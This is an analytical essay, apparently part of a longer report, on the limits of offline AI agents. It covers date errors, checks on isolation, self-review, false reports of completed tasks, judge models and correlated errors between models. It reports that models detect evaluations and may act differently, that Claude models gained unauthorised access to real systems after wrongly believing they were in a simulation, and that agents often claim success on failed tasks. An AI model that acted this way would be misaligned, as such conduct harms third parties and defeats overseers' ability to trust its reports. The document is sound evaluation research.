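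A model with strong prior assumptions can reject good evidence. Storyboard18 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025 and forgot to turn on its search tool. The model kept answering that it was still 2024 and called the news articles and screenshots he showed it fabricated. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the same model treating a nonfiction newsletter as fiction because of its 2025 date. These are anecdotes about one model that is now a year old, but an offline agent can't turn on a search tool to check the date.

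### What the requester meant

Two people can word a task the same way and want different things. "Upgrade the library because of the security flaw" might mean moving to the newest version or making the smallest change that removes the flaw. Either upgrade may pass all the tests. If the project's last ten upgrades were small, a small one is probably right this time too, although the requester may have had a reason to want something else.

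More time and better tools don't remove this problem. The researchers who compared machine-made patches with the developers' fixes couldn't judge most of the differences they examined, often because they had no specification. An internet search wouldn't have helped. A connection is useful for questions of meaning, as for approvals, mainly because the agent may be able to reach a person through it.

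### Whether it is isolated, and whether the task is a test

An offline agent can't prove that it is offline. A failed download shows only that one attempt to reach one address failed, and another route may be open.

A successful connection doesn't prove that the agent has reached the real internet, either. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome's AI agents* (2026) describes how Google's Chrome team tests browser agents in a closed environment with thousands of simulated websites. When an agent requests a real address, such as www.youtube.com, a local program intercepts the request and returns an artificial page with a certificate for that address. The browser accepts the certificate because Google has installed its own trust root in the browser. Whoever sets up a machine chooses its trust roots, so a check that relies on them can't expose a deception by that person.

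Models can often guess when they are being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment with 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests. On the transcripts of agents at work, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All nine models guessed "test" too often. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, according to UK AI Security Institute (AISI) figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

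These guesses depend on clues, such as odd formatting or artificial web pages, and test designers keep removing them. Google's engineers first marked planted attacks in the page address, then moved the mark out of sight because models kept noticing it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if test tasks have the same distribution as real ones, any suspicion the tasks raise would probably arise about equally in both. The last fraction in Bayes' rule is then 1 again, so the suspicion is not evidence. The operator can't settle the matter by writing "this is not a test" in the instructions, because a test could include the same line.

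An agent that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do real damage. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that models may behave badly if they detect that their actions in a simulation will have no consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, when misconfigured tests had left them connected. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in three incidents, and Anthropic later added a fourth.

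The operator has to check from outside the sandbox that the agent is isolated, by examining the firewall and the network traffic. The changes described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* include a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed.

### Turning an uncheckable claim into a conditional one

When an agent can't check a claim about the world, it can still report what its files show. For example, it can't confirm offline that a library has no known flaws, but it can fully check whether its database copy of 1 December lists any for version 4.2.1. If the copy lists none, the agent can report "no known flaw as of the database copy of 1 December". Someone who reads the report on 10 December can then see that it doesn't cover the last nine days.

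In Halpern and Moses's terms, a group has distributed knowledge of φ if one member knows ψ and another knows that ψ implies φ, even if neither knows φ alone. In task C, the agent knows that if nobody has published a flaw in version 4.2.1 since 1 December, the version has no known flaws. A person with a connection can check in the morning whether anyone has published one.

One lookup or question has to be enough to settle the condition. "Assuming everything is up to date, the upgrade is safe" is useless because nobody can look up "everything". The agent should also identify the copy it used, preferably by hash, and keep the condition attached to the claim. If it records only "library safe" in the task queue, the agent handling a later task will treat that as a fact.

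| Task | Claim the agent can't check | Conditional claim | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Version 4.2.1 is safe to use | It passes the test suite and has no known flaw as of the database copy of 1 December | A current copy of the database |
| D | The owner agrees to this deletion | If the note of 3 November is genuine and still stands, and "old" means more than a year old, it covers these four files | The owner |
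| E | The customer received the refund | The ledger shows that the company sent it on 28 November, and the bank file of 9 December shows no return | The bank or the customer |

Conditional claims work best in task C. The agent can prepare the upgrade on a separate branch, run the tests and attach the condition, and nobody has to use the result until someone has checked a current database.

In task D the conditional claim is just as accurate but far less useful, because the agent can't undo the deletion if it turns out that the owner never agreed. She can see from the claim exactly what to confirm, but it gives the agent no authority to delete anything. Whether the agent should ever act on such a note or wait for her is a separate question.

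In task E, a statement in the draft can become false between when the agent writes it and when somebody sends it. The files may support "Your refund has not been returned to us" at 02:00, but the refund may have been returned by the time somebody sends the reply at 09:00. The agent should date every such sentence or mark it for the sender to check. "We are sorry for the delay" needs neither if there was a delay.

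## How well does an agent judge its own work?

Once an offline agent has run every available local check, it can rely only on its own opinion. It can reread a draft reply to a customer and decide that the wording is right, or look over a patch and report the task as done. This is self-evaluation, a verdict the agent reaches without outside evidence or a gate (a check that must pass before a task counts as done). Models can improve some kinds of answers by rereading them, but their reports that a task is done are less reliable, and they usually overestimate their chances of success.

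### Reviewing an answer without new information

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no outside information. The harness sends the first answer back with a request to look for mistakes, and the model writes a new answer. If the harness also sends a test result or a person's comment, the correction is no longer intrinsic. A coding agent that fixes a line after reading an error message can evidently use the message, but it might not have found the mistake without it.

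In the best-known result, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models frequently fail to improve their answers to reasoning problems by reviewing them. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that accuracy often fell after the review. Some earlier studies had found gains, but these came partly from using the correct answers during revision, and nobody has those answers in real work.

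Newer models do better, and how much better depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on six benchmarks in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. The largest gains came on SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false to make a long formula true. Reviewing its own answers raised Mistral Large's score from 35% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%. Review removed about two thirds of the SAT errors on average across the five models. Pooled over all models, review raised the score on every benchmark, though two of the five models got slightly worse on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems.

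SAT suits self-review because a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how checkable each type of BBEH problem was, and self-review helped more on the types rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). But on such problems an offline agent can often run a local check that works better than self-review, such as a short program that checks a SAT solution without error. The study didn't compare self-review with other uses of the extra computing time, such as solving the problem several times and taking the most common answer.

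*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) found a similar spread with older models. In the Self-Refine method, the model criticises its answer and then rewrites it. This raised average scores by 22 points on GPQA (a set of hard science questions), 7 on mathematics problems and only 1 on commonsense questions. The GPQA result is a little suspicious because the starting score was 18.6%, below the 25% or so that guessing would get on questions that normally have four options. Some of the gain may come from repairing badly formatted answers. On programming problems, one intrinsic method added 4 points and another lost 5.

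The same study tested Reflexion, a correction method designed to use external tools, with and without those tools. On school mathematics problems, Reflexion gained 3 points with tools and lost 19 without them. An offline agent may still have useful tools, such as a test runner, but a correction method that relies on web search could make the agent's work worse when there is no connection.

Stronger models seem to gain less from reviewing their own work. *DeepSeek-V3*'s scores hardly changed in the tests by Tie and colleagues, who suggest that it already corrects itself while writing the first answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers the alternative explanation that strong models make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to fix. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can often find a slip by redoing the calculation, whereas an error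 in how it set up the problem looks just as reasonable the second time. In task B, an agent that adds a column wrongly may notice on rereading, but one that assumed all the invoices were in euros will probably assume so again.

Review can also raise false alarms. *ExeCRE* (2026) counts how often self-correction methods for code flag correct programs for changes. Two existing methods did so on a large number of problems, and one of them, ConTested, ended with lower accuracy than it started with. In one example, the first solution passed all the real tests but failed a test that the model had generated.

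### When a review lowers accuracy

A simple model shows when these false alarms outweigh the repairs. Let a be the probability that a right answer survives a review, and b the probability that the review repairs a wrong one. If p₀ is the share of right answers at the start and pₜ the share after t reviews, then

$$p_{t+1} = a\,p_t + b\,(1-p_t)$$

Accuracy stops changing when a review spoils as many answers as it repairs. Setting both sides equal gives the limit p*, and each further review multiplies the distance from it by a − b:

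$$p^* = \frac{b}{1-a+b}, \qquad p_t = p^* + (a-b)^t\,(p_0 - p^*)$$

Suppose a = 0.95 and b = 0.10, so that each review leaves 95% of the correct work correct and repairs 10% of the rest. With repeated reviews, accuracy approaches 0.10/0.15, or 67%. If the agent got 32 of its 40 tasks right (80%), one review on average spoils 1.6 of the 32 and repairs 0.8 of the other 8. Accuracy falls to 78%, and after ten reviews it is 69%. An agent that started at 50% would improve towards 67% too.

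Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, calling a the "confidence level" and b the "critique score". They measured both from a single review and used them to predict the next few rounds. The predictions closely matched five rounds of actual reviews on eight models and eight datasets. When they deliberately changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. They call the limit an "upper bound", which is misleading for an agent that starts above it, since its accuracy then falls towards the limit. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates and reports that Liu and Meng (2026) also arrived at them independently.

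*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) uses the change in accuracy from one review, (1 − p)b − p(1 − a), to explain why accurate models have little to gain. Here p is the accuracy before review, b is the chance that review corrects a wrong answer, and a is the chance that it leaves a right answer right. An accurate model has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. At an accuracy of 95%, review helps only if b is more than 19 times as large as 1 − a, the chance of spoiling a right answer.

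Stav and colleagues published results detailed enough to calculate a and b. The last column of the table shows the results if both stayed the same in every later review.

| Problems and model | Before | After one review | a | b | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 35% | 65% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 89% |
| BBEH open-ended, DeepSeek V3.1 | 35% | 47% | 0.93 | 0.22 | 76% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 85% | 0.97 | 0.25 | 88% |
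| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 34.5% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 34% |
| Expert-level multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 13.5% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 14% |

Gemini 3 Pro has roughly the same a as the worked example but a much higher b, so it gains slightly at 84%. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers to the expert-level questions, but its score still rose because so many of its first answers were wrong. The model was probably guessing both times.

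The limits in the table are probably too high. Questions still answered incorrectly after one review tend to be the harder ones, so b should fall with each round. The theory also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer, but an agent's prompt usually includes its earlier reasoning too, and the agent may repeat it. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated rounds did not consistently raise accuracy, regardless of model size.

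To repair an answer, a model must notice the fault and then fix it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested only the second step in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They gave 19 models short writing tasks with strict requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The rate was 56% for Qwen3 32B, 46% for Gemma 2 9B and 17% for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model. In failed runs, the model often returned to a draft it had already tried.

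An operator can run models such as those in the Qwen and Gemma families on an isolated machine. Even with a perfect local check, some of these models may leave many tasks unfinished, and the check would not be the cause. Size is also a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76% of cases, well ahead of a Qwen model four times as large, and it kept a large lead over three other models of roughly its size when all four started from the same drafts.

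### What is a "done" worth?

An agent usually judges its own work implicitly, by stopping and saying that the task is done. A false success is a task that the agent reports as done when the actual state shows that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures this most directly, by comparing agents' closing messages with the records the agents were supposed to change.

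Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. A program plays the customer, the agent looks up and edits records, and another program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state. Advani collected 9,876 runs by models from 8 families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical false success, the agent tells an airline customer that it has changed the booking and sent a refund of $686, but the database contains no such change.

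For each failed run, Advani searched the closing message for phrases in which the agent claimed success ("has been processed") or admitted failure ("I'm unable to"). He labeled messages with both or neither as unclear. He checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Successful runs | 1,404 | 3,134 | 3,608 |
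| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| Failures in which the agent claimed success | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Failures that the agent admitted | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Unclear | 17% | 24% | 18% |

These percentages are shares of failed runs, but someone reviewing a list of tasks marked done needs to know how many of those tasks actually failed. In the airline data, 45% of 393 failures is about 177 false claims of success. If the agent also claimed success in all 1,404 runs that did succeed, it made 1,581 claims, and 11% of them were false. The same calculation gives 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom. Counting the unclear airline messages as claims of success raises the airline figure to 15%.

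An agent's report that a task is done is therefore a weak check. The agent reports success on all the work it gets right and on 45% of the work it gets wrong, so a report of success raises the chance that an airline task is right only from 78% to 89%. The report's reliability depends heavily on how hard the work is. If an agent with the same habits succeeded in only 35% of its tasks, nearly half of its reports of success would be false. An operator can't assume that 11% of success reports will be false in another queue without knowing roughly how often the agent succeeds there.

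In telecom, the simulated customer can inspect and change the state independently, for example by looking at a phone's settings, whereas in airline and retail only the agent can change the records. An agent may be less inclined to claim a repair when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such domain, has just 15 false successes, and differs from the others in many ways. An agent working through a queue overnight has no customer checking the result, so the airline and retail figures are probably the better guide.

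Models differed widely. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, the Anthropic models in 30 to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani read this reasoning and found that it argued the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani also found false success in a different kind of agent. In AppWorld, coding agents do chores in simulated apps for email, shopping and music, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in that field, 1,425 (75.8%) said "success". The status field removes the need to interpret a closing message, but the figure covers a narrow set of runs. Advani excluded two agent designs that write "success" whatever happens, and 3,120 runs that ended without an entry. The models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are also much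 older than those in the tau2-bench data. Agents made false claims most often on the easiest tasks, where they stopped after relatively few actions.

### Judges and text classifiers

A common way to catch false reports is to have another language model read the record of the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judge models with five instructions and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

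The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones in tau2-bench when Advani removed the agent's closing message, which suggests that the message had been misleading it. Giving judges the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen, didn't help. Judges rated a run as more likely to be complete when the closing message sounded confident, whether or not the action had worked. In AppWorld, where there is no closing message, they rated runs with long sequences of actions as more likely to have succeeded. Advani's judges worked only from the record of the run. The next section covers whether a separate evaluator does better with access to the files.

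Simple text classifiers did better than the judges. One of them counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false success. It scored 0.85 in tau2-bench on tasks it had not seen in training. A related classifier scored 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

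The classifier takes about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor, so an offline machine could use one. Flagging 10% of a queue of 40 tasks would flag four, about two of them false successes. Going by the overall rate in tau2-bench, roughly one more false success would go unflagged. The operator would need labelled examples from the company's own work, because a classifier trained on airline runs scored only about 0.7 on retail runs, and vice versa. With 50 to 100 examples of each kind, scores returned to around 0.8.

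The classifiers don't seem to rely mainly on the phrases Advani used to label false successes. He labelled them by phrases in the closing message and trained the classifiers on the same messages, but accuracy barely fell when he hid the closing message. The AppWorld result, an AUROC of 0.95, looks better but is less useful because that dataset contains only failures. The classifier was separating false claims from admitted failures, which the status field already does. Classifiers also read only traces of the work. For the airline booking, a program that looks up the booking in the database is a better check than reading the text.

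### Asking the agent for a probability

An agent could give the probability that it succeeded instead of just reporting "done". These probabilities are useful if they are calibrated and discriminate between success and failure. They are calibrated if, for example, the agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80%. They discriminate if tasks that succeed get higher probabilities than tasks that fail. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

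Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to three models. They then asked a fresh copy of the model that wrote each patch to inspect it and estimate the chance that it was right. The copy could read the code but could not run tests.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Estimate when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
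| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, so the tests may have rejected some good patches. But even if every patch for a broken task were correct, the three models' success rates would be at most about 65%, 52% and 57%, and all three would still be overconfident. The models' estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58.

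For each model, a copy that had seen only the task and the original code was slightly better at telling successes from failures than a copy that had seen the finished patch, although the differences are too small to be certain with 100 tasks. On a task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the model gave a 45% chance of success before the work and said that the biggest risk was knowing the exact name of a setting "without external reference". After seeing a neat patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. The first estimate was more useful for an offline agent because the model had identified the fact it was missing.

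Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates, as the table shows. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so it became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches, though this difference might be due to chance. In one case the bug-hunting copy noticed that a later function would drop the field the patch had added, and rightly gave 25% where the ordinary reviewer had given 85%. The extra scrutiny roughly doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch.

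Agents can also become overconfident late in a long run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. In a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chances by 12 percentage points during the first ten steps and overestimated them by 42 points during the last ten. Successful runs usually finish early, so most of those still going at step 41 are failing, and the model didn't lower its estimate nearly enough to reflect that.

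The number of steps taken so far predicted success better than the agent's own stated probability of success, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.53. For Llama 3.1 8B, the stated probability scored 0.29, so the runs it rated more likely to succeed were more likely to fail. Models were also confident when they made mistakes. When Qwen3.5-9B made its first mistake, it gave that action an average 86% chance of being right, and only one in ten of those runs succeeded. In most of those runs, the agent got back to where it had been before the mistake, but it had used up too many steps.

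Both of these are small models. Lin and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 300 questions that require looking things up in several documents. It answered 72% correctly but was overconfident at every step, by about 25 points early in the run. On these short runs of two or three steps, its probabilities distinguished successful runs from failed ones better than the step count did. So whether an agent's confidence is worth recording depends on the model and the work, and a stronger model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that 11 models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones.

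*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search and similar tools make agents overconfident by returning plausible but unreliable material. Taking away web search might reduce that overconfidence, but searching a folder of old company documents could also make an agent overconfident.

An operator with records of past runs can correct an agent's overconfidence. If tasks that the agent gave a 90% chance of success succeeded half the time, the harness can replace 90% with 50%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of correction before treating the numbers as probabilities. The correction improves calibration but doesn't help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. When Lin and colleagues corrected Llama's estimates, calibration became nearly perfect, but the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, because the corrected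 number was almost the same for every run.

Other methods try to get more information from the run itself. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimate success from features of the whole run, such as how stable the model's output was, and report better calibration and discrimination than existing methods on eight benchmarks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding it when its stated probabilities matched the final outcome. Before training, its confidence predicted the outcome about as well as guessing in three simulated environments. Afterwards it scored between 0.68 and 0.85 on recorded runs. But a formula using only the step number and the length of the output scored about 0.8 in all three environments and beat the trained model in two.

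Hathidara also found that the model had learned to recognise, from its first step, which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a score could help the operator decide which of the 40 results to look at first, but not whether any particular result is right, so the gates in the queue should not depend on it.

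## Does a second model help if it sees only the same files?

Advani's judges saw only the record of a run. A reviewer on the agent's own machine can also open the files, compare each change with the previous version and run the finished program, so it may find something that the first model overlooked or never tested. But if the files would be the same whether a claim is true or false, the reviewer can't use them to check the claim either. Even when the files do show whether a claim is true, two models often make the same mistake.

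### Three ways to accept a change

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes the most direct experiment on this question. An agent repeatedly edited a small website to get more visitors to sign up. It could change the landing page, the signup steps and the marketing text. After each edit, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial visitors would sign up. The count depended on the size of the page, the number of signup steps, the length of the text and whether the page had a clear signup button. The agent didn't know the formula and couldn't reach the simulator, which ran on a separate network.

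The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit:

- **The agent's own report.** The harness kept any edit that the agent had actually made and given a reason for.
- **A judge.** A stronger model read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to reject an edit unless there was evidence for it, and they warned that decorative additions can bloat a page and cost signups.
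- **The simulator.** The harness kept an edit only if the signup count rose, and told the agent the new figure.

After a rejection, the harness restored the last accepted version and gave the agent the reason. Each method ran three times with six edits per run, for 54 edits in total. The agent claimed all 54 were improvements, but 56% brought no extra signups.

The table gives averages over the three runs. The site started with an average of 33.3 signups.

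| What decided | Edits accepted, out of 18 | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Useful edits rejected | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 18 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The judge | 9 | 44% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 8 | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run that relied on the agent's own report, the first three edits removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, and signups rose from 33 to 104. The next three added customer praise and an email field to the landing page. These are common ways to improve a signup page, but here they lowered signups to 91, though the agent recorded all six edits as improvements.

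The judge caught some of these mistakes. It accepted 5 of the 8 useful edits and 4 of the 10 that brought no gain, and those 4 all reduced signups. So 56% of the edits it accepted were useful, compared with 44% of all the edits it reviewed. With so few edits, chance could easily explain that difference.

The judge's reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because the change looked clean, but signups fell by 23 because the page had become too large. It judged that two other rewrites had broken links and rejected them, though they would have added 15 and 16 signups. It could calculate a page's size from the files, but not how many signups a larger page would lose.

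The simulator also missed a problem. When the agent removed the step in which visitors confirm their email address, the simulator counted a gain of 7, but the judge flagged that the change would only produce unverified signups. Many businesses would consider that a problem. The usefulness of an external check, which draws on something the agent's machine doesn't hold, depends on what it measures.

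### The same judge with the answer in the files

Park and Choi then gave the agent and the judge a task with a visible definition of success. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge wrongly accepted no edits, and it accepted every edit that met one more requirement. The agent's own report was still useless as a check, since half of the edits accepted on that basis achieved nothing.

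This contrast is the main evidence, because several of the other results follow from the definitions alone. The simulator method accepted only edits that raised the count, so it could not accept a harmful edit and its signups could never fall. Relying on the agent's own report meant keeping every edit, so its 56% is the agent's rate of unhelpful edits. The judge's results were not fixed in advance. It accepted bad edits only when the answer depended on a formula that wasn't in the files. A careless judge would probably have made mistakes on the visible requirements too.

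The control isn't perfect. Checking five requirements is also easier than predicting what visitors will do, which may explain part of the judge's improvement. Giving the judge the simulator's formula for the original task would have been a cleaner test. Unlike in the original task, the bad edits in the control task were harmless, such as polishing text that already met the requirements.

In an early version of the control, the software cut off part of the judge's input, and 17% of the edits the judge accepted achieved nothing. That figure fell to zero once the judge received the whole files, the exact changes and its earlier verdicts. An operator who uses a reviewing model overnight should check that long files reach the model in full.

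Another variation tested whether seeing the simulator's signup counts had helped the agent choose better edits. The harness hid the counts and told the agent only whether each edit had been accepted. Final signups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the counts. Keeping or discarding each edit therefore seems to have mattered more than giving the agent detailed feedback, although three runs are too few to rule out a modest effect from the counts.

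The paper is a draft report of a small pilot with one agent model. The final signups in the three simulator runs ranged from 92 to 130, and Park and Choi don't claim that the ranking of the three methods is stable. They also chose the simulator's formula, and one that rewarded customer praise would have made both the agent and the judge look better. They defend their choice by citing research on large online experiments, where by some reports about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help. That research makes the direction of the result believable, but the 44% is weak evidence about other work.

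They also changed the definition of their main measure after registering it. The registered version counted only accepted edits that left signups exactly unchanged. By that definition, all three methods score zero, so the main hypothesis can't be tested. The new version also counts edits that reduced signups, which is more sensible because losing signups is worse than leaving them unchanged. The paper gives the results under both definitions, but the finding is still best treated as exploratory.

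### An evaluator that can use the product

Anthropic had more success with a separate evaluator that could use the finished program as well as read its code. Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre, especially in design. So it split the work between a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator, all running on Claude.

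Before the generator wrote any code for a feature, it and the evaluator agreed on written criteria for considering the feature done. One stage of a project had 27 criteria. The evaluator then tested the running application with Playwright, a program that controls a web browser. It clicked buttons, sent requests to the server and inspected the database. It scored the result on several scales, and if any score fell below a fixed threshold, it sent the work back to the generator with a list of faults.

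The evaluator can click through a running application offline if the browser, Playwright and everything the application needs are already installed. This gives it new information, since a button that does nothing when clicked may look fine in the code. Anthropic's results are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer helps if it only reads the files.

The separate evaluator also needed tuning. In early runs, it found real faults but then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The developer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with and rewrote the instructions. The verdicts became reasonable only after several rounds of this, and the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features. Because this tuning depends on a person's judgement, an operator would have to do it before leaving the agent alone.

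Anthropic asked a single agent and the three-agent system to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison used only one request, and the system's planner had also expanded it into a list of 16 features, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

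The evaluator became less useful when Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The evaluator was "unnecessary overhead" on tasks that the newer model could handle alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music production program, it found that the record button captured no sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. It was less help with how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear.

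### How often two models make the same mistake

A second model is useful as a reviewer only if it catches some of the first model's mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often that happens with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models picked the better answer in each of 400 pairs for which the right choice was known, and on average a model was wrong about 8.3% of the time. When one model was wrong, a second was also wrong 64% of the time, compared with the 8.3% expected if their mistakes were independent.

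The table applies these rates to 1,000 decisions, assuming that both models are wrong 8.3% of the time.

| | Independent mistakes | Mistakes shared at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrong | 83 | 83 |
| Both models wrong | 7 | 53 |
| Models disagree | 152 | 60 |
| Wrong share of the decisions they agree on | 0.8% | 5.6% |

If the two models made mistakes independently, fewer than one in a hundred of the decisions they agreed on would be wrong. At the measured rate, agreement only lowers the chance of an error from 8.3% to 5.6%. Disagreement is more informative, because the first model is wrong in 30 of the 60 decisions on which the models disagree. A person who checked only those 60 would find 36% of the first model's mistakes.

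These figures may not carry over to reviewing files, because they come from questions with only two options. Two models that both get such a question wrong always give the same answer, while two reviewers of a patch can be wrong in different ways. Some questions are also harder for all the leading models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for this, the average correlation between their mistakes fell from about 0.47 to 0.28, though a reviewer that shares a mistake will miss it whatever the cause.

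Adding more reviewers helps less than you would expect. If n reviewers have an average correlation ρ between their mistakes, the average of their votes is about as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. For the three models above, ρ is 0.56 and the formula gives 1.4. However many reviewers an operator adds, the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.8 here. The formula describes how much the average vote varies, so it doesn't directly predict how often a majority will be right. In this case the majority was right 93.3% of the time, slightly better than the 92% average for a single model. Three independent models with the same accuracy would have reached about 98%.

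In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found the same pattern in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By the formula, their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong, whereas independent voters of the same quality would almost never all make the same mistake. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Some of the errors are debatable, because the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

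Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model marks another's answers, it accepts the mistakes they share, so better models seem to make the problem worse.

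In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Models also make similar mistakes about things they can't check in any file. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. An operator who asks three models whether a customer will accept a reply may get much the same guess from each.

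### Voting on code

The idea of using independent versions of a program is much older than language models. Several teams write the program from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. An experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that such programs often fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning.

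*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, varying the agent, model and programming language. Each program ran on a million random inputs. A single program failed on 387 of them on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, a vote of three programs that each failed at the average rate would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

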